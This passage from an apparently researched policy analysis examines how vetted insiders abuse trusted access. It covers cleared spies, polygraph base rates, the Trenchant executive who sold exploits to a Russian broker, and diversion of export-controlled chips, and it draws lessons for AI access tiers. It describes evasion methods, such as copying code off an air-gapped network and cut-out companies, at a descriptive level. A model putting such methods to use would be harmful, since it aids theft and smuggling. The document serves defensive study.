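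People who handle secrets have more opportunity to sell them, just as bank staff have more opportunity to embezzle, so none of this means that clearances make people disloyal. The falling share of cleared spies also doesn't show that vetting improved, because prosecutors increasingly pursued other offences that Herbig counts, such as breaking export controls or acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

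Known cases are rare. The 37 cleared people known to have begun spying between 1990 and 2015 amount to about 1.4 a year, or roughly one for every 3 million of the 4.2 million people eligible in 2019. The true rate must be higher because some spies escape notice, but even if investigators miss 99 out of 100, it would be only about one in 30,000 a year.

Money was the main motive in almost half of the 209 cases. Resentment, usually over treatment at work, was the main motive in 27. Coercion was the main motive in only five, all of which began before 1980, so coerced employees are probably a much rarer problem than greedy or resentful ones. Herbig cautions that the motives are judgements based on public sources, and that spies tend to describe their motives favourably after they are caught.

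Spying for money rarely made anyone rich. Among the 172 people whose payments are known, 94 received nothing, half of them because investigators caught them before they could hand anything over. Only four, including Aldrich Ames, made $1 million or more. In most cases, investigators looking for unexplained wealth would therefore find none, although a check for debts might still identify someone who needs money.

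Of these people, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. An employer that watches only for approaches by foreign agents will therefore miss how most of these cases began. For an AI access tier, this suggests that many of the people who misuse their access will look for a buyer themselves.

Spies who passed information often kept doing so for a long time. Of the 155 who passed anything, 117 continued for at least a year and 56 for at least five years. The 99 who spied for less than five years could have done all their spying between two reviews of a Secret clearance.

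Herbig is encouraged that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Some of that fall may not be real. Someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of the study, and undiscovered spies aren't in the data. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuba recruited in 1983, wasn't publicly known as a spy until 2013.

Surveillance and tips account for about 60% of the known ways investigators detected these people. Herbig includes suspicious polygraph results only in a mixed category of other methods, alongside chance discoveries during unrelated investigations, and does not list routine reinvestigation at all. The public evidence suggests that vetting contributed much less to catching them than surveillance and tips did, although agencies hide or blur how they catch spies.

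### Why it is so hard to screen for rare offenders

Even an accurate test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with the polygraph, a machine that measures bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. An examiner can make the test easier to fail, which catches more spies, or harder to fail, which spares more innocent people.

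| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,245 |

The third row is the number of spies who fail the test divided by the number of all people who fail it. Under the strict setting that is 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598), or 0.5%. The test wrongly fails only 16% of innocent people, but there are 9,990 of them, so the innocent people who fail far outnumber the eight spies.

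The lenient setting passes nearly everyone and catches hardly any spies. Before the test, any employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing the strict test cuts the chance to about a quarter of that, a worthwhile reduction, but passing the lenient one barely changes it. The National Research Council concluded that the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI reported so few failures that their programmes must miss most deceptive people.

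Ten spies in 10,000 is also a pessimistic assumption. With only one, about 1,600 innocent people would still fail the strict test, and it would have a one in five chance of missing the spy.

Doctors handle the same problem by following a crude test with a better one. Suppose a second test were as accurate as the strict polygraph and made its mistakes independently. If the 1,606 people who failed the first test took the second, about 256 innocent people and six of the ten spies would fail again. About one in 41 of these suspects would be guilty, and the group would be small enough to investigate. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests but found no serious studies of doing so, and it noted that no more accurate test exists to follow the polygraph. It recommended that a failed polygraph should at most start an investigation.

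One case in PERSEREC's files went roughly that way. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph 16 months later, in October 1995. Investigators then put him under surveillance and looked into his travel and finances, and this follow-up proved the case. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, 13 months after the test. By then he had given the Russians the identities of all the CIA trainees he had worked with.

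Continuous vetting also has few guilty people to find. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026 and rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. The high-risk alerts alone would number about 10,000 for that one department and quarter, while PERSEREC's records contain 209 spies from the whole country over almost seven decades.

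Those alerts need not be mistakes, since a criminal charge may be a good reason to review someone's access whether or not the person would ever leak. But it would be wrong to use a high-risk alert or a clean record to judge whether someone is spying or loyal. The reviews also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A manager at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions.

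### How cleared people got past the checks

Some spies were already working for a foreign government when they applied for a clearance. Velazquez recruited Ana Montes for Cuba while both were graduate students. In 1985 the two travelled there secretly for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. She reported to the Cubans for 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001. The National Research Council worried about this kind of preparation because people can learn to alter every response that a polygraph measures, and people with more to hide have more reason to learn how.

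Kendall Myers joined the State Department because a Cuban intelligence officer had told him to look for work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. The department cleared him first for Secret and later for Top Secret information. His wife, Gwendolyn, never had a clearance but copied the notes and documents he brought home. They spied for about 30 years. Myers admired Fidel Castro. The couple took no payment and he came from a wealthy family, so a review of his finances would have turned up little that looked suspicious.

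Other people changed after the government had cleared them, and then concealed the change. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was a contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance. In 2011, aged 59, he began a relationship with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, and he later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but self-reporting works less well when people have something serious to hide. Bishop reported her under a masculine version of her name.

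The age at which people begin spying makes this problem worse. Just over half of the spies who began after 1990 were at least 40 when they started. An investigator vetting them early in their careers would have had to predict a divorce, a grievance or a love affair decades in advance.

Sometimes an approved company was the weak point. In the mid-1980s, Acme Reporting Company transcribed testimony, some of it Top Secret, for federal agencies and congressional committees. One of its messengers, Randy Jeffries, had no clearance. He had lost a clerk's job at the FBI and then spent several years in drug rehabilitation. Acme nevertheless had him tear up classified papers for disposal. After two months, he took a stack home and offered it to the Soviets. Investigators found that Acme had lied to government auditors about its security procedures, and the auditors changed their methods as a result.

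Acme's case is the closest of these to an AI access tier, where the provider also approves a company and then relies on it to control its staff. The government had the advantage of sending auditors, but Acme deceived them.

### What vetting may prevent

Every case in PERSEREC's records is a failure of some kind, so the records cannot show what vetting achieved. They leave out would-be spies whom agencies refused to hire, because those people never had secrets to sell. Other people may have wanted to spy but never applied because they expected the investigation to expose them. Defenders of vetting can reasonably argue that these two groups matter more than the 209 people in the records.

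The National Research Council accepted part of this argument even for the polygraph. Fear of the test probably deters some violations and some unsuitable applicants, and it prompts others to confess. These benefits depend on people believing the test is accurate, whether or not it is. The council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real. It also expected the effect to fade as people learned that a test didn't work.

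Suppose that 20 of 100,000 applicants would leak if admitted, and that an agency refuses 6% of all applicants. If its refusals are unrelated to leaking, it keeps out about one of the 20. If the people it refuses are ten times as likely to leak as those it accepts, it keeps out about eight, which would be impressive for a background check, but still admits about 12.

In practice, nobody knows the starting figure of 20. If 12 people leak, the agency might have excluded eight others or none. It cannot find out by watching the people it refused, because they never had access. Deterrence is even harder to measure, since the people it deters may never apply.

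Comparing agencies doesn't settle the matter either, because they count their denials differently and foreign governments presumably try hardest to recruit spies where the secrets are most valuable. The CIA and the NSA could therefore have as many spies as agencies that refuse almost nobody, even if refusals work well. A better test would compare people who only just qualified with people who qualified easily, since the people who only just qualified should leak more often if the guidelines predict leaks. With fewer than two known cases a year, that comparison might take decades.

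Vetting may prevent many leaks, but we cannot tell how many from the published data. That is a poor reason to abandon vetting, but trusting it too much is dangerous. The National Research Council warned that agencies might relax other precautions because their staff had passed a polygraph. Verified access tiers are designed to relax safeguards for people who pass their checks.

### How an AI tier's checks compare

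The checks on AI users are much lighter than those for a clearance. Anthropic's target for its most open tier is two days, compared with 243 days for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance. Continuous vetting might alert the government if a clearance holder is later charged with a crime, but an AI provider would probably hear of a charge against a user only from the recipient organisation.

The penalties differ too. Of the 66 people in PERSEREC's most recent group whose sentences are known, 63 went to prison. A tester who breaks a provider's rules may lose only an account, although using that account to attack a hospital would also be a crime.

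In other ways an AI provider is better placed than a government. It runs the model and can record every request, whereas a government cannot see what a cleared employee memorises. Removing access also accomplishes more, because a former member of an AI tier can no longer use the model, while a former clearance holder may still remember secrets. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down secrets from memory for FBI agents he believed were Russian agents.

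The base-rate problem is also less severe when people first apply. Nearly all clearance applicants are who they claim to be, and very few are spies. Applicants to an AI programme may include far more impostors, because fake and borrowed accounts are traded. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are frauds, and that a check is only as accurate as the strict polygraph. It would flag 800 frauds and 1,440 honest applicants, so more than a third of those flagged would be frauds. A reviewer could sort through them with a reasonable amount of work. Frauds would make up less than 3% of those who passed, compared with 10% of all applicants.

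The same check would do very little to find the one employee in a thousand at an honest firm who will sell access next year. AI companies can expect identity checks to keep out many outsiders who pretend to qualify, but even the full clearance process has not been proven to predict which insiders will misuse their access. Limiting what one person can do and detecting misuse quickly are therefore likely to matter more than a longer background check.

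## How did government hacking tools leak from the people who built them?

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The case closely resembles what could go wrong in an AI access tier that permits offensive work, because Trenchant's staff write exploits for approved customers and the thief was the company's trusted head. Court records also show how the files left, what the buyer agreed to pay and how long the thefts went on.

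### A thief with every permission

L3Harris, a US defence contractor, created Trenchant in 2018 by merging two Australian firms it had bought, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had built the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock a terrorist's iPhone after an attack in San Bernardino, California. Trenchant sells to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes, a partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

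Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* gives the fullest account of Williams's career. He worked for Australia's counterpart to the NSA, in a team that tested products before the government used them on classified networks. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, and in October 2024 he became its general manager.

That career would have reassured almost any vetting officer. By his own account, his depression and anxiety began in early 2020, about four years after he joined the firm, and he first offered a tool for sale in April 2022. Like several of the spies in Herbig's study, he seems to have changed after his employer came to trust him.

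Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. An air gap is a good defence against remote hackers, but Williams had physical access to the network and copied files onto a portable hard drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices. He then moved the files to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He sent the files to the buyer through encrypted channels.

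Williams also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on the secure network. In July 2025 FBI agents asked him how someone might steal code without setting off the company's internal alarms. He suggested that a person with access could download it to a phone or an external drive. He later admitted stealing code this way.

### A sale with a maintenance contract

The buyer was Operation Zero, an exploit broker. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments, and Operation Zero advertises that its customers include the Russian government. Prosecutors say Williams chose it because it paid the highest prices on the open market.

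Williams approached Operation Zero under the name John Taylor, using an anonymous email account, and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In September 2023 Operation Zero publicly raised its prices for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) says it is unclear whether the broker ever knew who John Taylor was or where the code came from.

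The broker may not have needed to know, because under the contracts it paid the first instalment only after confirming that the exploit worked, and owed further payments only while the exploit kept working. A software maker can disable an exploit by fixing the flaw it uses, so Williams also stood to earn money for updates that got round a fix. In one contract he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

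These terms gave the broker a reason to want Williams to stay in his job, because a thief who still works at the company can supply repairs and new products as well as the files he has already taken.

The contracts promised more than $4 million in total. The Justice Department says Williams received $1.3 million, about a third of that. Zero Day points out that the court documents give only the upfront payments, so he may have received more.

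Williams told the court that he had been suffering from burnout, depression and financial difficulties. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, including more than $775,000 in 2024, and that any money troubles came from luxury spending. He spent over $700,000 on holidays and agreed to forfeit 22 watches, some of which were fake.

The two explanations are compatible, since a well-paid person can still spend more than he earns. But checking his finances might have achieved little, because the head of a defence company could plausibly afford a Porsche and a $300,000 deposit on a house, purchases that would be suspicious for a junior tester.

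### The inquiry that Williams oversaw

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a broker was selling a component of one of its products, opened an internal inquiry, and had Williams oversee the investigator.

The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. The only breach it reported was a former employee improperly connecting an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November.

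In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He told the news site TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

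*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that Williams ran the leak investigation and fired a developer. The statement of facts filed with his guilty plea is strong evidence that he oversaw the inquiry. It is less certain that he deliberately framed the developer. Prosecutors say he stood by while the developer took the blame, but Zero Day found nothing in the court documents about whether he had directed suspicion at the developer.

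In June 2025 Williams signed a $500,000 contract to sell an eighth tool, and he delivered it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He confessed at a second interview on August 6, after the agents confronted him with the contracts, receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts.

According to the Justice Department, he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him. The last known delivery came shortly before the first interview, according to Zero Day's dates, and instalments were due until September, so the later dealings may have been payments.

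Williams had been selling for about 30 months when the FBI warned Trenchant, and stopping him took almost ten more months. The first clue came from outside the company, when a broker was found to have its code.

The inquiry may have done more harm than no inquiry at all. It gave the FBI a reassuring description of the secure network and, if the developer's account is true, led to an innocent person losing his job. It may also have shown the thief what the company knew. A firm can avoid this by having the investigator report to someone without access to the missing material. At Trenchant, that would probably have been someone at the parent company.

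### The sentence and the $35 million estimate

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had sought nine years. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

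The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, which Williams admitted. The figure appears to come from Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked the judge to order full repayment. Zero Day reported that in May she ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, which together is less than a third of what prosecutors requested.

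The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate. Both are far larger than Williams's gain. The $11.3 million he must repay is almost nine times what he is known to have received, so an insider's reward can greatly understate the damage.

Neither figure includes harm to anyone whose devices were hacked. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, but they have not publicly identified a victim. Williams acknowledged harming the US and Australian intelligence communities. Part of that harm may be that a rival who studies a spying tool can learn to recognise it.

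His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, which Trenchant could legally have sold to anyone without government permission. The Justice Department says they were meant only for the US government and select allies. Both could be true, since a company can restrict its sales more than the law requires.

The defence also said that Williams had picked the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. That claim is impossible to check while the tools remain secret, and he had no control over what his buyer did with them. The defence added that nobody had proved he knew the tools would reach the Russian government, but this is hard to accept as a sign of innocence because the broker advertised that government as a customer.

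On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury and State Departments sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes this as the first use of a US law against the theft of American intellectual property. The sanctions block any property the targets hold in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. They may make Operation Zero less attractive to sellers who hope to spend the money in America, although Williams was already willing to use a false name and launder his payments.

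### Where stolen tools go next

Williams sold the Russians at least one more tool after he recognised that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, says that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but does not name the user.

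A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna shows more clearly how far such tools can spread, although nobody has established how it first leaked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains, each combining several exploits to get through a phone's successive layers of defence. Together the exploits covered iPhone software versions released from September 2019 to December 2023.

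Google's researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer they found it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it to attack selected iPhone users in one region. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location and searched them for bank details and cryptocurrency.

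The attacks became less selective with each new user that Google saw. A government agency has reason to use an exploit sparingly, because each attack risks revealing it. Criminals who acquire it after the flaw has become known have more reason to use it widely before the remaining targets update their phones.

In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the flaws that let the attackers in, but the criminals were still exploiting it almost two years later on phones whose owners had not installed the update. Google also warns that several groups now have the kit's more advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws, so patching the old flaws does not make those techniques useless.

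Coruna may have begun as an American tool. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security firm iVerify, said it was "very likely" developed by or for the US government. He later called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The code contains detailed notes in native-level English, but this is weak evidence by itself, since many countries have programmers who write English that well.

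*Coruna*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, gives stronger evidence about the kit's origins. Kaspersky had earlier discovered a spying campaign against iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. The Coruna kit exploits two of the flaws used in that campaign. This overlap alone would prove little, because details of the flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

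But Kaspersky examined Coruna's code and found an updated version of the original Triangulation exploit. Four other exploits were built on the same framework, two of them after Triangulation became public. Someone with the original code had evidently kept improving it. Russian officials have blamed the NSA for Triangulation, but Kaspersky does not identify who built either set of tools.

It is not publicly known whether Coruna came from Williams. The kit reached its first known user while he was still selling tools, and Trenchant developed iPhone exploits, but prosecutors have never revealed which software his eight tools attacked. Nextgov discusses both cases in the same article without claiming that the kit came from Trenchant, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. A dishonest employee could have leaked it, but the public evidence is equally consistent with a hacked computer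 or a legitimate customer who resold the kit.

The worst known outcome followed the theft of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had developed. It became public in 2017, and attackers then used it in two destructive campaigns: WannaCry, which Nextgov attributes to North Korea, and NotPetya, which it links to Russia.

| | Williams's eight components | Coruna | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
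| Maker | Trenchant | Unconfirmed; iVerify suspects the US government | NSA |
| How it got out | The general manager copied and sold it | Unknown | Theft, then public exposure |
| First public or official sign | FBI warning, 30 months after the first sale | Google caught it in use in 2025 | Exposure in 2017 |
| Known later users | A South Korean broker | A surveillance firm's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals in China | North Korean and Russia-linked attackers |

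Publishing an exploit makes it available to every attacker, but also lets the software's maker see it and start on a fix. An exploit sold in secret reaches fewer people but may work for much longer.

### How stolen tools differ from stolen access

Once Williams had copied a file, Trenchant could neither see who was using it nor disable it. An AI provider can log activity on a leaked account and close the account, but it has no such control over exploits that a tester makes with a model once they leave the tier.

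| | Stolen exploit | Stolen or rented model account | Exploit made with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner or provider see it in use? | Only if someone catches an attack | Yes, request by request | It can see the exploit being made, but not used |
| What ends its use? | Victims install a fix | The provider closes the account | Victims install a fix |
| Can the thief replace it after a fix? | Only with help from someone skilled | Yes, while the account works | Yes, while someone still has access |

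Fast detection helps more against an insider who wants many exploits than against one who needs only one. Suppose a corrupt tester makes one exploit a day and each stays useful for 200 days. If the provider closes the account after 20 days, the buyers get 20 exploits, or 4,000 days of use. Closing it after 10 days halves that. But if the tester needs only one exploit and makes it on the first morning, closing the account on day 10 instead of day 20 doesn't reduce how long that exploit stays useful.

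Operation Zero agreed to pay for updates because exploits stop working when software makers fix the flaws they rely on. A tester with access to a model could sell the same service by asking the model for a new version after each fix. Closing the tester's account would leave them to do that work alone or with a weaker model, so late detection is better than none, even after the first exploit has been sold.

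If the provider has kept the requests and answers, it can also work out which flaws a dishonest tester exploited and report them to the software's makers. Doing so would have harmed Trenchant's business much more, because its customers were paying for tools that depend on flaws staying unfixed. Most defensive users of an AI tier want the flaws fixed anyway.

A provider's records of what its model produced might also help to identify the source of an exploit used in an attack. Trenchant could recognise its own component because it had the original. A security firm may have no list of everything its testers generate, but the provider could compare the captured code with its records. Failure to find a match would not clear anyone, because a careful tester could rewrite the code, just as Williams removed identifying details from his files before selling them.

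These detailed records make customers easier to investigate, but they would also tempt the provider's own staff and increase the damage a dishonest employee could do. Williams could take tools from across his company because he had access to all of them. Similarly, an employee at an AI company who could read every customer's requests might collect exploits from hundreds of security firms without asking the model for one.

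A provider that reports its suspicions to a recipient organisation may alert the culprit, as with the Marlow director who rented out a seat. The provider's inquiry, unlike Trenchant's, can start from records that the suspect doesn't control, but the provider would lose much of that advantage if it showed the suspect what it had found. A second contact at each organisation, outside the team that uses the model, would be a simple precaution, though it would help little at a firm of three people.

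### Whether brokers would buy what a tier produces

An exploit made with an AI model should be easier to sell than access to the model. A broker can test the exploit and need not care how the seller got it. Someone who rents an account has a harder time checking which model they are using, and buyers have paid relay services for one model and received another. A tester at a firm admitted to an access tier could therefore misuse their access for profit without sharing a login.

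If AI models make such exploits plentiful, prices could fall. A broker would have less reason to offer $2 million for one, and a lower price would tempt fewer people. But many more people would have something to sell. In 2022 a person usually needed rare skills or a job at a company like Trenchant to supply a broker, while a vetted tester with a capable model may need neither.

Exploits that are still hard to make, such as complete chains against an up-to-date phone, will probably continue to fetch the highest prices. Providers could reasonably watch requests for these more closely than requests for routine work on old software, particularly when a firm's usual clients wouldn't need them.

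### The case for using contractors anyway

Some activists responded to the Williams case by questioning whether private companies should develop exploits for governments at all. Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, considers the leak almost as serious as one from a Five Eyes agency, but thinks governments have no realistic alternative to private developers. The NSA needs exploits that stay secret for years, while the FBI may want one for a short investigation and must be ready to defend its methods in court. Uren argues that private firms meet a real need because an agency like the NSA would be reluctant to risk its best tools on such cases, and many smaller agencies cannot build their own.

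This is a good argument for having contractors, but it does not settle how much any one person at a contractor should be able to take. Uren expects governments to respond by encouraging tougher personnel security. That might help with some future employee, but Williams already had a long record of trusted service, and Trenchant's most obvious weaknesses were that one person could access every product, copy it to a portable drive and supervise the investigation into the theft.

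AI providers also have to trust outside firms with capable models, because they cannot find and fix every flaw in the world's software themselves. But they don't have to give the head of each firm the freedom that Williams had. A director who manages contracts may not need an account at all, and a tester hired to examine one hospital's network has no obvious need to see the results of every other job.

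## How do approved buyers divert export-controlled goods?

An export licence lets a named foreign buyer have goods that the seller's government withholds from others, much as a verified access tier does with AI models. Some buyers then pass the goods on. US officials visit a small share of buyers to check what happened to the goods. In published results from recent years, about a fifth to more than a third of these checks had unfavourable results. Officials mostly pick cases that already look suspicious, so the rate among ordinary buyers is unknown and probably much lower.

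### What the buyer promises

Two US departments license most sensitive exports. The State Department covers weapons and other defence articles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) describes how the State Department licenses private sales. A US company registers and then applies for a licence for a particular sale. Officials may verify the buyer and may ask the Defense Department to assess the security risk. They then approve the sale, approve it with conditions, return the application for correction or refuse it. The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of these sales in fiscal 2025.

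The buyer normally signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the goods and for what. The terms of the sale also restrict passing the goods on. Sending them from the first foreign country to another is called a re-export, and it may need its own US licence even if no American company takes part.

Such promises are of little use unless somebody can find out when a buyer breaks them, so both departments run end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials verify that the buyer is genuine before anything ships. In a post-shipment check, an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are still there and being used properly.

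### How the goods move on

The largest US case about AI chips involves servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of them to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, intermediaries that hide the real buyer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The charges have not been proven.

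According to the indictment quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers working with the defendants moved most of them to China. The first sale in such a scheme can look proper on paper because the named buyer exists, pays and takes delivery. The offence happens later, when the seller has usually stopped checking. If the allegations are true, a senior person at the seller also knew where the servers were going, a problem that vetting the customer would not have fixed.

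*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two routes as the most likely for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy chips in fairly small batches from resellers in several countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud computing company, buy large volumes of chips directly from manufacturers and re-export only some of them.

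The cloud company is harder to expose because an inspector who visits will find a working data centre full of chips. It resembles a penetration-testing firm whose director rents out one of its 30 seats while staff use the other 29 for honest work.

Smugglers also disguise the goods in transit, sometimes by relabelling them as tea or toys. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect because smugglers combine several tactics in one scheme.

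An inspection helps prevent diversion only if the inspectors look for it. Epoch AI cites reporting on a broker whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by staff from the chipmaker Nvidia. The staff wanted to ensure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled, so the visit evidently did not stop the deal.

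### What the checks find

The State Department calls its checks Blue Lantern. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports the results for fiscal 2022, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises those for 2024 and 2025 in separate notes. Commerce's figures come from its annual report and from its Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus.

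| Programme and fiscal year | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern, 2022 | 226 closed | 67 (30%) | No separate category |
| Blue Lantern, 2024 | 341 closed | More than a third | No separate category |
| Blue Lantern, 2025 | More than 350 closed | 27% | No separate category |
| Commerce, Russia and Belarus, 2022–2023 | 676 done | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| Commerce, all countries, 2025 | 1,840 done | No figure given | No figure given |

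Much of the severalfold gap between Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate and Commerce's comes from different definitions. Commerce rates a check unfavourable if the officer finds signs of misuse or diversion, and unverified if the officer cannot complete it, for instance because the buyer will not cooperate. The State Department counts refusal to cooperate with a Blue Lantern check as unfavourable, and this was the most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025, with 55 cases. Adding Commerce's unverified checks to its unfavourable ones gives 132 of 676, or 20%, which is much closer to Blue Lantern's rate.

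An unfavourable result also does not prove that a buyer diverted anything, and the reasons for one differ widely. In 29 of the 2025 cases, the State Department had damaging information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable. In 20 it could not confirm the order or the delivery, in nine it could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage. Including reasons not listed here, the total is 118, but 27% of 350 cases is only about 95, so some cases must have had more than one reason.

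The regional samples are too small to support strong conclusions. South and Central Asia's unfavourable rate rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but only about 16 of the new checks in 2025 (4%) were there.

### Why the failure rate misleads in both directions

The State Department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 entities and uses it to flag licence applications for possible checks. Commerce's specialists search shipping records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. This is a sensible way to use a few hundred visits, but it means the results describe suspicious cases.

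Suppose that buyers divert 1,000 of 100,000 shipments. Officials are good at spotting suspicious shipments, so 300 of the 2,000 they flag have been diverted. They have time to check 400 of the flagged shipments, and they find 60 diversions. The failure rate of these checks is 15%, which is 15 times the true rate of 1%. But officials have missed 940 of the 1,000 diversions, and 700 of those were in shipments that didn't look suspicious, so checking every flagged shipment would not have found them.

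Nobody can correct for this bias by estimating how likely each shipment was to be picked, because the specialists at Commerce kept no record of why they chose one shipment over another. The inspector general found that most of the specialists it interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. One looked back 12 months for candidates, and another looked back up to five years.

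The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024. The bureau selected 642 of them, or about one in 14,600, for a post-shipment check. Most of the exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the rate for dangerous goods must be higher, but the audit does not show how much higher.

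Officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and the bureau's managers learned this from the auditors. Another 13 checks had unsatisfactory results, but staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list, so those buyers did not get the extra screening that is supposed to follow.

A favorable inspection result can also be wrong, because the officer sees the goods on one prearranged day and the buyer can move them the next week.

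An AI provider will face the same distortion if it reviews only the accounts that its alarms flag. It would learn how often flagged accounts are misused, but almost nothing about the rest. Reviewing a random sample of accounts would let it estimate the rate of misuse across the whole tier. These reviews are far easier for a provider with the logs on its own servers than for an officer who has to fly to a warehouse.

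### The Validated End-User programme

The Validated End-User programme in US export control closely resembles a vetted access tier. The US Commerce Department approves a foreign company in advance, and suppliers can then send it specified goods without applying for a licence each time. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China received manufacturing equipment and supplies this way. In September 2025 the department published its revocation of the programme's authorisations in China.

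The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the factories' exemption a "loophole". It now requires licences and uses them to control how much the factories can make and how advanced their technology is. In the annual report, the bureau objects that equipment reached China without a case-by-case decision, but it does not accuse the factories of passing anything on. A government that approves a company once gives up the chance to reconsider as the company grows, which is a drawback even if the company keeps every promise.

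There is still a good case for such programmes. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. A factory may stand idle while it waits two months for a part, and officials who review routine shipments to well-known manufacturers have less time to examine unfamiliar buyers. A large manufacturer also has more to lose from being caught than a shell company does. The State Department accepts similar reasoning for close allies and has an exemption for authorised users in Britain and Australia.

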